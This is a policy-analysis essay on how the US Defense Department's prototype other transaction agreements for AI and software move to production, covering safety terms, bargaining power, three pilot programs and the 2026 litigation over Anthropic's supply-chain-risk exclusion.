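GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) is the best public evidence on what DOD does after a prototype. It covers cost, tracking and delivery, but GAO did not examine AI safety terms. Auditors compared federal contract data for fiscal years 2021 to 2024 with DOD's reports to Congress. They also reviewed the plans of 18 Army and Space Force weapon systems that had used prototype OTs, and interviewed the officials in charge. The systems were mostly missiles, air defenses, artillery and satellites. GAO picked them from groups of programs that used OTs heavily, so the results do not generalize to all of DOD.

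DOD committed more than $16 billion to prototype OTs in fiscal 2024 and about $2 billion to production OTs. Many of the 2024 prototypes were unfinished, and the $2 billion excludes production under standard contracts, so the gap does not mean that most prototypes fail.

Nobody knows how many prototypes led to standard production contracts, because DOD's contract database identifies production OTs but not those contracts. DOD collects them by hand for its annual report to Congress, with poor results. GAO found that only seven of the 48 contracts listed for fiscal 2023 qualified. The Defense Innovation Unit, the successor to DIUx, has kept better records. It awarded 450 prototype OTs between fiscal 2016 and 2023 and moved 62 projects, or 14 percent, into production.

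The DOD Office of Inspector General (2022) had already warned that DOD had no policies for tracking production OTs. GAO recommended that DOD systematically track the standard contracts as well, and that it report fully on which consortium members do the work. DOD agreed with both recommendations, but GAO still listed them as open in January 2026. Until DOD has such a record, outsiders can't list the AI prototypes that became standard contracts or compare the terms of those contracts.

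Ten of the 18 weapon systems had switched or planned to switch to standard contracts without using the follow-on authority. Two planned to use that authority, and two would deliver satellites through prototype OTs alone. The other four, including a howitzer program that the Army had canceled, had no settled plan.

Officials gave several reasons for preferring standard contracts. The first, which bears directly on safety terms, was the risk that a company could withdraw without the government's consent. Some OTs allow this, but standard contracts generally do not. When DOD changes the type of contract, it may therefore be trying to remove the company's right to withdraw, among other terms.

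Officials wanted more information about costs. One who had signed a production other transaction (OT) thought the government would have got a better deal under a standard contract. Army officials who had intended to use them said their leaders told them the programs were too expensive for production OTs. Other programs needed more development before production. One part of DOD had turned down requests for production OTs because it had too few experienced agreements officers.

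AI models may be less likely than missiles to switch from an OT to another type of contract for production. According to GAO, DOD has typically used production OTs for software, IT systems and weapons based on commercial products, and officials considered OTs better suited to these products and to companies that rarely work with DOD. DOD's current acquisition strategy also calls for OTs for prototypes and follow-on production "where appropriate", according to MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026). But it makes commercial products and services the default, so DOD could also buy a finished model under a commercial license.

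### One set of terms under three routes

Suppose a developer hosts a model for 500 users at one military command, under a prototype OT with four safety terms. The command may not use the model to search purchased location data on Americans. The developer must give 30 days' notice before an update. The developer's cleared staff may read a sample of the logs each month. The developer may leave on 60 days' notice if DOD breaches the agreement and does not fix the breach. DOD then declares the prototype a success and wants the model for 50,000 users. The table shows what is likely to happen to each term.

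| Prototype term | Production OT | Negotiated standard contract | Commercial license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on location searches | Continues only if the parties write it into the new agreement | Needs a negotiated clause, unless the model still counts as commercial and keeps its license | Continues if the developer's usage policy contains it and the parties attach the policy |
| 30 days' notice of updates | Continues if both sides want it; DOD may ask for acceptance tests as well | Needs a negotiated clause | The developer's standard update terms replace it, perhaps with less notice |
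| Monthly log sample | DOD has to agree again, now for 50,000 users | Ends unless the contract gives the developer access to the records | The developer sees what the license allows it to see as host |
| Right to leave | Continues if DOD accepts it | Usually ends, and the developer may have to keep working during a dispute | Depends on the license, and federal terms may require work to continue during a dispute |

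The parties could copy all four terms word for word into a production OT, but negotiating it also lets DOD reopen them. Hegseth's order on "any lawful use" would give DOD's negotiators a reason to start with the ban on location searches.

When a developer negotiates a standard production contract, the right to leave is the hardest term to keep. In exchange, the developer can use the claims process in the Contract Disputes Act, which applies to a standard production contract even if the prototype was built under an other transaction (OT) agreement.

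The commercial license is the best way to secure the use restriction, but it could leave DOD worse off on updates. The command had 30 days to prepare for a change, and a developer's ordinary terms may let it make the change before the command has had that time. The commercial license is also available only if the model still counts as commercial after any military training it received during the prototype.

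DOD could also avoid the transition by extending the prototype. The old terms would then stay in force until both sides signed a change. The two satellite programs in GAO's sample do something similar, buying each new generation under another prototype OT. But DOD's guide warns that prototype projects "should not go on indefinitely", and an office that wants 50,000 users on a model would find it hard to call the work a prototype.

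### How bargaining power shifts before production

The developer and DOD both come to depend more on the deal during the prototype, though not necessarily equally. An example with invented figures shows how a difference in dependence can determine whether the production contract keeps the ban on location searches.

Suppose production would earn the developer $30 million, but it must first spend $15 million on clearances and classified hosting that it could not use elsewhere. Before spending that money, it would give up a net gain of $15 million by refusing DOD's terms. Afterward, it would give up the full $30 million, because it could not recover the $15 million. If keeping the ban is worth $25 million to the developer, it would refuse DOD's terms before spending the money but accept them afterward.

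DOD's bargaining position depends on how much it would cost to replace the model. If unrestricted use is worth $20 million to DOD, and replacing the model would cost $40 million in new tests, retraining and delay, DOD does better to accept the developer's ban on certain uses than to switch. If a competitor's model already runs on the same network, replacement might cost only $10 million, and DOD does better to switch. The agreements with eight companies for classified networks have moved DOD closer to this second situation.

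A company may refuse to give up a red line for any amount of money. Anthropic refused DOD's terms when its models were the only ones permitted in classified settings, and DOD chose to spend months replacing them rather than accept the company's limits. But a developer with less money, or with investors who expect a large production contract, may find it harder to refuse after the prototype than before it.

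DOD's guide advises officials to use their bargaining power early by setting the success criteria and the production price while companies are still competing, before selecting a prototype for production. A developer has as much reason to settle the safety terms at that stage, before it has spent the $15 million.

The license in the prototype OT could say that DOD may use the model after the prototype only under an agreement that contains the listed safety terms. DOD would still be free not to buy, but another office could not make its own production award on looser terms unless the developer agreed. The license should also cover other contractors, because section 4022 allows an agreement to let DOD give another company a prototype or production items as government equipment.

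DOD has good reasons to resist accepting all of the developer's terms. It would be fixing terms for uses it cannot yet foresee, and it can't lose a system that 50,000 people rely on with only 60 days' notice. The developer can answer that wider use makes the ban and the log access more important, since a forbidden search is harder to notice among 50,000 users than among 500. The two sides could keep the ban and the log access in the production contract and replace the developer's right to leave with a long handover period, which would give DOD time to install another model.

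## What happened to the terms of three software pilots

Three military software projects that began as prototype OTs have expanded well beyond the pilot stage. C3 AI's maintenance software moved to a production OT, which the Air Force later enlarged. Microsoft's combat headset also reached production, and another company then took it over. The 2025 frontier AI agreements, or at least OpenAI's, seem to have grown through amendments while remaining prototype agreements. The full text of these agreements is not public, so most of what is known about their terms on use, updates, data and exit comes from announcements, audits and redacted records.

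### C3 AI and aircraft maintenance

C3 AI, a California software company, began working with the Defense Innovation Unit in 2017 on predicting when aircraft parts would fail. Its software combines maintenance logs with sensor and flight data to identify the parts most likely to break, so that crews can replace them before they do. One of the first aircraft it covered was the E-3 Sentry, a radar plane. In January 2020 the company received a five-year production OT with a ceiling of $95 million. In May 2025 it announced that the Air Force had raised the ceiling on this work from $100 million to $450 million.

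There is no public sign that the two sides argued about permitted uses. A program that predicts when a pump will fail is little use for surveillance, so its narrow purpose limits the military much as a use restriction would. But that limit comes from the product and does not cover the company's other software. In December 2021, C3 AI announced a separate production OT, with a ceiling of $500 million, that let any part of DOD buy its products for modeling and simulation. A company that wants to limit its software to one purpose has to write that purpose into each new agreement.

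Data matters more in the C3 AI case because the predictions depend on Air Force records, and a model trained on them mixes the company's software with government information. The announcements do not specify who owns the trained models, whether C3 AI may use what it learns to serve commercial airlines, or what the Air Force would receive if it changed suppliers. These questions became more important in 2023, when the Air Force made the software its official system for predictive maintenance. Forecasts get worse as parts and missions change, but it is not publicly known whether the Air Force can retrain the models itself or has to approve new versions.

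GAO reviewed predictive maintenance across the armed forces in December 2022. It found limited progress and said the services did not consistently measure whether the method worked. GAO was examining the services' programs, not C3 AI's contract, but if the Air Force does not measure results, it will struggle to show that a vendor has missed a performance target or to justify leaving the contract. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, raises a similar concern about military AI in general, noting that the Defense Innovation Unit has fast-tracked contracts for experimental drone technology while many claims about how well military AI works remain untested.

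### IVAS, a headset that changed hands

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) is an Army headset, based on Microsoft's HoloLens, that shows soldiers maps, night vision and aiming information. The Army signed a prototype OT with Microsoft worth about $480 million in November 2018. It followed this in March 2021 with a production OT with a ceiling of nearly $22 billion over ten years.

In February 2019 a group of Microsoft employees published an open letter asking the company to cancel the contract, stop developing weapons technology, and publish a policy on acceptable uses. Many had worked on HoloLens without expecting it to help soldiers kill. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, refused, saying that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms.

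The protest is not known to have changed the agreement. The employees were not a party to it, and Microsoft did not share their objection. A ban on use in combat would also have contradicted one of the agreement's stated aims, which was to make soldiers more lethal. Even if the employees had persuaded Microsoft to adopt a general usage policy, it would have changed nothing for the Army unless Microsoft had then persuaded the Army to accept it.

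Poor test results did far more to slow the project. In a 2022 field test, most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as headaches, eyestrain or nausea. They also hit fewer targets with the headset than with their existing equipment, and took longer to engage them. In April 2022, DOD's inspector general had warned that the Army had not defined how much soldiers had to like the headset before it bought more, and that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on equipment soldiers might not use. Congress then refused most of the money the Army had requested for headsets in 2023 and paid for a redesign.

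All of this happened after the production award. The Army had agreed to a price ceiling for ten years of headsets before it had a headset that soldiers would accept. It avoided most of the cost because a ceiling does not oblige the government to order anything. In practice, the Army could stop buying regardless of the termination clause.

In February 2025 Microsoft and Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, announced that Anduril would take over production and all further development of the hardware and software. The Army approved the change that April. Microsoft remained the preferred supplier of cloud services.

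The government usually replaces a contractor through a novation, in which it accepts a new company in the old one's place. The new contractor takes on the obligations written into the agreement, so a term on data rights or notice of updates would remain in force unless the parties changed it. Promises outside the agreement do not pass to the new contractor. For instance, Microsoft had told employees that they could ask to move to other work if they objected to military projects, but Anduril is not bound by that promise. Microsoft's cloud terms could still restrict how Anduril uses its services, but the Army may not be a party to those terms.

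An AI developer could ask for a clause that forbids transferring the agreement without its consent, or that ends the license if a successor weakens the safeguards. Such a clause might not cover a merger, because the company that signed may continue to exist under a new owner. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) describes how SpaceX acquired the Grok models by merging with xAI's parent.

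The headset's terms are open to negotiation again. In September 2025 the Army awarded Anduril and a competitor, Rivet, separate prototype agreements for a successor to IVAS.

### The released records and their gaps

The 2025 frontier AI agreements are better documented. With help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, The Intercept obtained records covering all four original agreements and some later amendments. Only one document, from OpenAI's agreement, deals with deployment on classified networks. Later versions add to the list of work the companies must deliver, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

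Both parties say the released text of modification P00003 was not the final version. If they are right, DOD's staff released the wrong file and could have made the same mistake with other documents in the set.

Public databases provide little of the missing information. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that in late February 2026 the main federal database for finding OTs began redirecting visitors to a site that requires an account. HigherGov, which republishes award data, still lists dates and dollar amounts, but not the terms.

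The four original agreements, including Anthropic's, were broad. They called for "iterative refinement" of models in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that this wording casts doubt on the companies' limits, since they announced red lines on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems". The phrase is weaker evidence than she suggests, because an autonomous system could be a driverless supply truck or a program that patches computers. But it does show that the purpose clause would not have kept the models away from weapons, so a company that wanted that limit needed a separate term.

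### OpenAI's agreement, amendment by amendment

OpenAI's agreement is the only one of the four whose growth outsiders can follow in any detail.

| Date | Event | What is known about the terms |
|---|---|---|
| June 16, 2025 | DOD announces the prototype OT | The ceiling is $200 million and most of the work is to take place around Washington |
| February 6, 2026 | Both sides sign a version of P00003 | It expands the original deal; the released text may be a draft |
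| February 27, 2026 | They sign a further amendment | It allows use on classified networks and places OpenAI engineers with military units |
| March 2, 2026 | OpenAI announces two more sentences on surveillance | The parties had not yet signed them |
| March 31, 2026 | Date of the latest available award record | The end date is now June 2027, and the award's value has risen by one dollar |

Judging by its number, P00003 followed at least two other modifications, which The Intercept does not describe. P00003 may be connected with GenAI.mil, DOD's platform for AI tools. It was signed three days before a February 9 report that DOD was adding ChatGPT to the platform, but The Intercept's articles on the records do not mention GenAI.mil.

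The two February amendments came three weeks apart, and Sam Altman called the second "definitely rushed". In June 2025 OpenAI had agreed to build prototypes mainly in the capital region. The second amendment, dated February 27, lets its engineers deploy to combatant commands, service components and "theatre components", much closer to operations. A company that negotiated its safety terms for office work in Washington would have reason to revisit them before accepting this change, especially the terms on what its staff may see and report.

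The unclassified record on HigherGov shows that the award's value rose by only one dollar, from $1,999,998 to $1,999,999, over a period in which OpenAI took on more tasks and a classified deployment. HigherGov does not explain the extra dollar. It may be a token payment, since lawyers sometimes add a nominal sum so that each side gives something in return for a change. Classified funds or another contract may have paid for the added work.

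OpenAI's later end date may not indicate growth. DOD expected both OpenAI's and Google's projects to finish in July 2026, but HigherGov's *HQ08832590013* already listed an end date of July 2027 for Google a month after the award. OpenAI's extra year may just have brought its agreement into line with Google's.

### How GenAI.mil grew

DOD launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It offered only Google's Gemini at first, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Officials said at the time that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow. The dispute with Anthropic ended the plan to add Claude, and DOD added the other two on August 31, 2026.

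The platform grew quickly. SiliconANGLE reported more than 1.3 million users at the beginning of May. By July the total was almost 1.7 million (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September the platform had more than 2 million users in one week, which would be about two-thirds of the people DOD built it for (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). These counts may not measure the same thing, since the May figure covers everyone who had adopted the platform since its launch and the September figure covers a single week. They also count someone who asked one question the same as someone who uses the tool all day.

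Accounts differ on what people can do on the platform. SiliconANGLE reports that users have built hundreds of thousands of AI agents. But an official told Vincent in September, "I can't build agents," and complained that the platform had no connection to email and no way for other software to call the models. That official said 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. Perhaps SiliconANGLE uses "agent" to mean a saved set of instructions, while the official meant a program that acts on other systems. The difference affects safety because a model that can only answer questions needs a person to carry out its suggestions.

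According to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, OpenAI agreed to "all lawful uses" on the platform but offered the same ChatGPT that the public gets, with its standard guardrails. Google and xAI had accepted the same clause earlier and also removed some restrictions from their models. OpenAI therefore gave up the contractual limit, but its model could still refuse a request that the contract allowed.

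This arrangement is compatible with DOD's request for models with minimal refusals, because that request concerned special "Mission Models" for national security. OpenAI could supply the ordinary product for office work and negotiate separately over the special models. It is harder to tell whether the standard guardrails were still in place at the August launch. DOD described the product, ChatGPT Mil, as a "familiar commercial experience" that is also "tailored to warfighter needs", and tailoring could include fewer refusals. Its announced purposes are mostly paperwork, such as planning, policy and logistics.

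DOD kept some control over when the product arrived. ChatGPT went through months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026), and nearly nine months passed between the first news of the plan and the launch. All three models on the platform are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. This testing gives DOD a form of acceptance test, whether or not one is in the agreement. But it is designed to protect data, so a model could pass it and still give dangerous advice.

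### Did a prototype become department-wide use?

Based on the released records, DOD appears to have expanded a prototype agreement through amendments until the whole department could use the result, without ever making a production award. This would matter because a large production award requires a finding that the prototype succeeded, a senior official's approval and notice to Congress.

This reading fits OpenAI's classified deployment well. The Intercept describes the February 27 document as the latest version of the 2025 agreement and says it permits the use of OpenAI's services across the military's classified networks. A month later, HigherGov still listed the agreement as a prototype. Altman expected further expansion to work the same way, saying that serving intelligence agencies would take "a follow-on modification". No production award to OpenAI has become public, although a classified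 award might not be disclosed.

The evidence for GenAI.mil is much thinner. If the $1,999,999 in OpenAI's record paid for the platform, it would cover less than a dollar for each of the 2 million weekly users, so another source of money or a very large discount is more likely. xAI's case is also uncertain because the supplier names differ. Vincent attributes the platform's Grok models to Starshield AI, while HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* lists the fourth prototype award under AIQ Phase LLC. DOD may be buying Grok for the platform under a different agreement, or the two names may belong to parts of the same group.

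Separate purchases do happen. Poulson found that US Cyber Command had a $3.5 million contract with OpenAI for training on its AI platform, about 75 percent more than the money obligated under the prototype agreement. The contract was active on March 2, when OpenAI announced that DOD's intelligence agencies would not use its services. Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, so the contract does not contradict the announcement. But an outsider could read the whole prototype agreement and still not know what rules applied to Cyber Command.

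Google's and xAI's unpublished agreements for classified networks could be amendments like OpenAI's or new contracts.

DOD can argue for expanding a pilot by amendment. The law allows prototypes that test a commercial product in military use, and some faults appear only when many people use a system for real work. Classified networks also differ enough from ordinary ones to justify a trial. This argument is reasonable for a few commands over a limited period, but it becomes hard to sustain once a tool is part of daily work across the department, because the statute defines production to include "continued or expanded use".

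One clear advantage of growth by amendment is that the developer starts with whatever terms it won in 2025. In theory, OpenAI could have accepted the new tasks and refused any new language on use. Anthropic tried something close to this when it refused to sign a classified deployment without its two prohibitions, and DOD responded by ending the whole relationship. The advantage is small if refusing one amendment puts the developer's other work with DOD at risk.

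### The four agreements since September 2026

Three of the four developers now supply models across much of DOD. In September, Emil Michael said Maven's users had found Grok "way faster" than ChatGPT or Claude, and that each model had strengths for different missions, according to Vincent. Later that month, DOD's chief AI officer rejected calls to slow AI development, telling an audience that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", Graham reported.

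Anthropic's agreement has effectively stopped, since DOD no longer uses the company's products and a federal appeals court upheld its exclusion from military contracts on September 25, according to Reuters. It is unclear whether DOD formally terminated the prototype OT or is letting it expire. HigherGov listed a two-year term from July 2025, so the agreement could still formally be in effect. While DOD was removing Anthropic's products, it was reportedly using a new one, Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April. SiliconANGLE described the model as highly skilled at finding unknown security flaws. If the report is right, DOD adopted a new Anthropic model despite its order to stop using the company's products, which suggests that it put access to the best model ahead of following that order.

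No public record shows that any of the four agreements has led to a production award. OpenAI's runs until June 2027 and Google's until July 2027. Before those dates, DOD will have to extend the agreements again, move to production or buy the models some other way, and the developers can raise their safety terms then.

### The three pilots compared

| | C3 AI | IVAS | 2025 frontier AI agreements |
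|---|---|---|---|
| Use restrictions | No public limit; the narrow product made one less necessary | Employees asked for limits and Microsoft refused; none is known | OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted lawful use, with some published or reported limits; Anthropic refused and lost its place |
| Safeguards and updates | Terms secret | Terms secret; bad test results forced a redesign, and Anduril now controls development | OpenAI says it kept its safeguards; Google and xAI removed some; the contract terms are mostly redacted |
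| Data rights | Terms secret, including who owns models trained on Air Force records | Terms secret; written rights would normally pass to Anduril | The companies and DOD share information, but rights in adapted models and usage records are not public |
| Termination | Terms secret; the Air Force raised the ceiling instead of leaving | Terms secret; Microsoft left by transferring the work with the Army's approval | Terms secret; DOD stopped using Anthropic's models, and the other agreements continue |

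## What the government can do when a developer refuses its terms

A developer that refuses DOD's terms can expect to lose the business, because DOD can decline to sign and buy from a competitor. Nobody disputed this in the lawsuits that followed Anthropic's refusal in February 2026. Dario Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who ruled for Anthropic in August, wrote that DOD may choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

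Declining to sign does not remove Claude from other companies' systems, and government lawyers argued that ordinary buying decisions could not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin answered that DOD's written justification had not mentioned this concern. Lin added that agencies can debar an unfit company, usually after giving it a chance to respond, and that contractors may not give a debarred company a subcontract above $45,000. But that rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include a standard AI model. DOD could have told each contractor not to use Claude, though that would probably have been slower.

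DOD instead turned to powers outside the contract. Notice & Comment contrasts this with winding down the relationship "through ordinary procurement channels".

### Powers outside the contract

Two statutes let DOD exclude a company as a supply-chain risk. Congress wrote the older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, out of concern in 2010 that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of a 2018 law that covers federal agencies generally. The D.C. Circuit set out the terms of section 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

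| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other subversion of a national-security system | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, data extraction, or other manipulation of information technology |
| What the government may do | Exclude the company from supplying technology for national-security systems | Exclude the company from an agency's contracts and from subcontracts for the agency's work |
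| What it must find in writing | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Other safeguards | The secretary must consult procurement officials and explain to Congress which lesser measures DOD considered | The company gets notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
| Where the company can sue | A federal district court, as Anthropic did | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

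The first row turned out to matter most. In its 2012 instructions for the older law, DOD described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The 2018 law doesn't include a word like "adversary", so the government can more easily use it against an American company with which it has a contract dispute.

A president can also order every agency to stop using a product, as Donald Trump did with Anthropic's products. The order cited no statute. It went much further than either designation, since neither could have stopped a civilian agency from using Claude for office work.

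The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president require companies to accept defense orders and put them ahead of other work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he might use it to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions. A developer could reply that the law requires it to fill an order first, but doesn't require it to accept whatever terms the government wants. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so neither court had to decide how far the law reaches. For a developer that wants to leave, the law is more worrying than a designation, because a designation ends the work while the law could force the company to continue.

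### From the ultimatum to the designations

Hegseth made both threats at a meeting with Amodei on February 24. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

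The next afternoon, Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave DOD and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that DOD would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which Lin later called a secondary boycott.

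Agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. The State Department told staff in an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub". Within days, the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

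DOD wrote its justification after the announcements. Emil Michael finished his risk memo on the next business day, Monday, March 2. Hegseth signed designations under both statutes on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive the section 4713 determination itself until March 19.

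Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, because only the D.C. Circuit can review a section 4713 exclusion. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) describes the D.C. Circuit filing.

The courts' early rulings differed. On March 26 Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. The injunction did not require DOD to use Claude or stop it from changing suppliers. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 exclusion but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control over how DOD obtains AI during a war. MeriTalk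 reported that contractors still could not use Anthropic's models on defense contracts.

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Judge Lin had to decide whether Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation were lawful. In the final judgment of August 27, she ruled against the government on nearly every claim.

Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts such as hidden code, and that a company arguing openly about contract terms does not fit the definition. In Lin's view, a vendor does not become an adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". The government argued that a company angry enough to criticize DOD in the press might go on to sabotage its model, but Lin found nothing in the evidence to support that inference.

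DOD had also skipped safeguards. Hegseth had stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but neither the internal records nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any. DOD's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with the company. He explained that a reorganization had given his office responsibility for AI risks, but DOD had not shown that the rule had changed.

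For its First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment. The government then had to prove that it would have imposed the same punishment without them. Lin relied on Hegseth's statements condemning the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and on a memo in which Michael treated its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as raising the risk. During two years under the same restrictions, DOD had praised Claude and given Anthropic a security clearance.

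Lin also used one of the government's arguments against it. Its lawyers said that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model no matter what rights DOD held under a contract. If so, Lin reasoned, Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting DOD's terms. This point is good but not conclusive, since DOD might have trusted a company that had just agreed to its demands.

Lin held that due process entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to reply before the government acted. DOD had not shown an emergency, and Anthropic could have quickly corrected DOD's mistaken belief that the company could switch off a deployed model. The ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic was the easiest issue, because the government conceded that no statute authorized it.

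Anthropic lost one claim because Lin found it had not shown that Trump clearly lacked the constitutional authority to tell agencies to stop using a product. The ruling against the order therefore rests on Trump's reasons for it and the lack of notice. A president who gave a similar order for better reasons and after a fair process might win.

### Why the Washington court ruled for DOD

The D.C. Circuit reviewed whether the section 4713 exclusion was reasonable, within the statute and constitutional, and upheld it 2–1 on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao.

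The D.C. Circuit held that DOD had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, and pointed to three facts. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. And a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left DOD unsure that the model would work when needed. According to Reuters, Judge Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail.

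The government's security argument is strongest when it focuses on the effect of a refusal. A unit that needs an answer during an operation is in the same danger whether the model refuses because of sabotage or because of a well-meant safeguard. This argument does not depend on Anthropic having bad intentions, or on the weak claim that it had a hidden switch.

The majority's account of the facts is open to challenge. According to Lin, the refusals at the CDC involved only the commercial version of Claude, and Amodei had told DOD before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the overseas use. DOD could still fear a future refusal, but these facts make past experience a weaker reason for that fear.

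The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that exclusion was a serious penalty, but it found no link between the advocacy and the exclusion. In the passage reproduced by Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas wrote that the "nub of this dispute was contractual." He noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding and that DOD had still included it in the 2025 awards. DOD acted only when the company refused a term that DOD considered essential.

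The majority rejected the due process claim because DOD had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then let the company contest them. The docket shows that Anthropic received DOD's decision on reconsideration by June 4. A second petition followed, and the court denied both.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she concluded that the statute did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not reach the First Amendment question. The statutory dispute is partly about the phrase "otherwise manipulate", which ends the list of threats. Anthropic can argue that because the phrase follows "sabotage" and "maliciously", it should cover only similarly hostile acts. DOD can answer that "manipulate" is a broad word and that Congress wrote "any person". *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary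 for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words suggest a narrower set of threats.

### How both rulings can stand

The two rulings can legally coexist. Lin applied a statute limited to adversaries, while the D.C. Circuit applied one that covers any person. Lin could not review the section 4713 exclusion, and the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing Trump's order or the secondary boycott. Neither court has to follow the other, so DOD could lose in California and still keep Claude out of its systems.

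Their accounts of DOD's motive are much harder to reconcile. Both courts relied on timing, but in his February 26 statement Amodei both refused the contract term and publicly criticized DOD, so the penalties that followed a day later could be a response to either. Michael's memo is better evidence for Lin's view, since it lists Anthropic's conduct in the press among its reasons. Hegseth's post gives the majority some support, because along with the insults he demanded access to Claude "for every LAWFUL purpose". DOD probably had both motives. If so, the outcome depends on whether it would have gone as far against a company that had refused quietly, and there is no such company to compare.

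### Which restrictions are in force

The table shows where the two final rulings left each measure.

| Measure | Position after September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exclusion under section 4713 | In force: DOD can keep Claude out of its systems and out of subcontracts for its work |
| Designation under section 3252 | Struck down |
| Trump's order to all agencies | Blocked, though an agency may still end a contract for lawful reasons |
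| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Blocked |
| Defense Production Act | Threatened but not used |

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, with no settlement mentioned in its summary. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed panel rulings favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing would not by itself lift the exclusion, since the court refused in April to suspend it during the case. The government's appeal of Lin's March injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, so it could also resume.

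Accounts differ on whether DOD formally ended Anthropic's own agreements. The Clearinghouse reports that DOD canceled them after the March notice, but government lawyers argued in the California case that the government had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts.

Some contractors may avoid Anthropic even where the law allows them to use its products. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at the law firm Blank Rome advised companies to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that uses Claude only for its commercial customers does not have to drop it, but separating that work from its defense work costs money, and a mistake could endanger its defense contracts.

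### What the rulings mean for contract terms

Both courts accept that DOD may stop buying from a developer because it dislikes the developer's restrictions. A developer therefore has no constitutional right to keep a contract on its own terms. Neither court found that Anthropic's two restrictions were unlawful or that DOD could not have agreed to them.

The rulings differ over how far the First Amendment protects a developer that refuses the government's terms. Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, it protects arguing for limits on military AI, but not declining to sign a contract without them. Lin gave more protection to the arguments a company makes in connection with its refusal, because contract talks can raise matters of great public concern. A developer that explains its refusal in public is therefore safer under Lin's reasoning, but the exclusion that actually binds Anthropic can be challenged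 only in the D.C. Circuit.

The courts also differed on whether a restriction can itself be a supply-chain risk. Lin said an openly stated contract term could not be one under section 3252. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's restrictions could support an exclusion under section 4713, but it relied on the contract terms together with the model's built-in refusals and the dispute over an operation. A written ban alone would be weaker grounds for exclusion, because a contract clause cannot make a model stop working.

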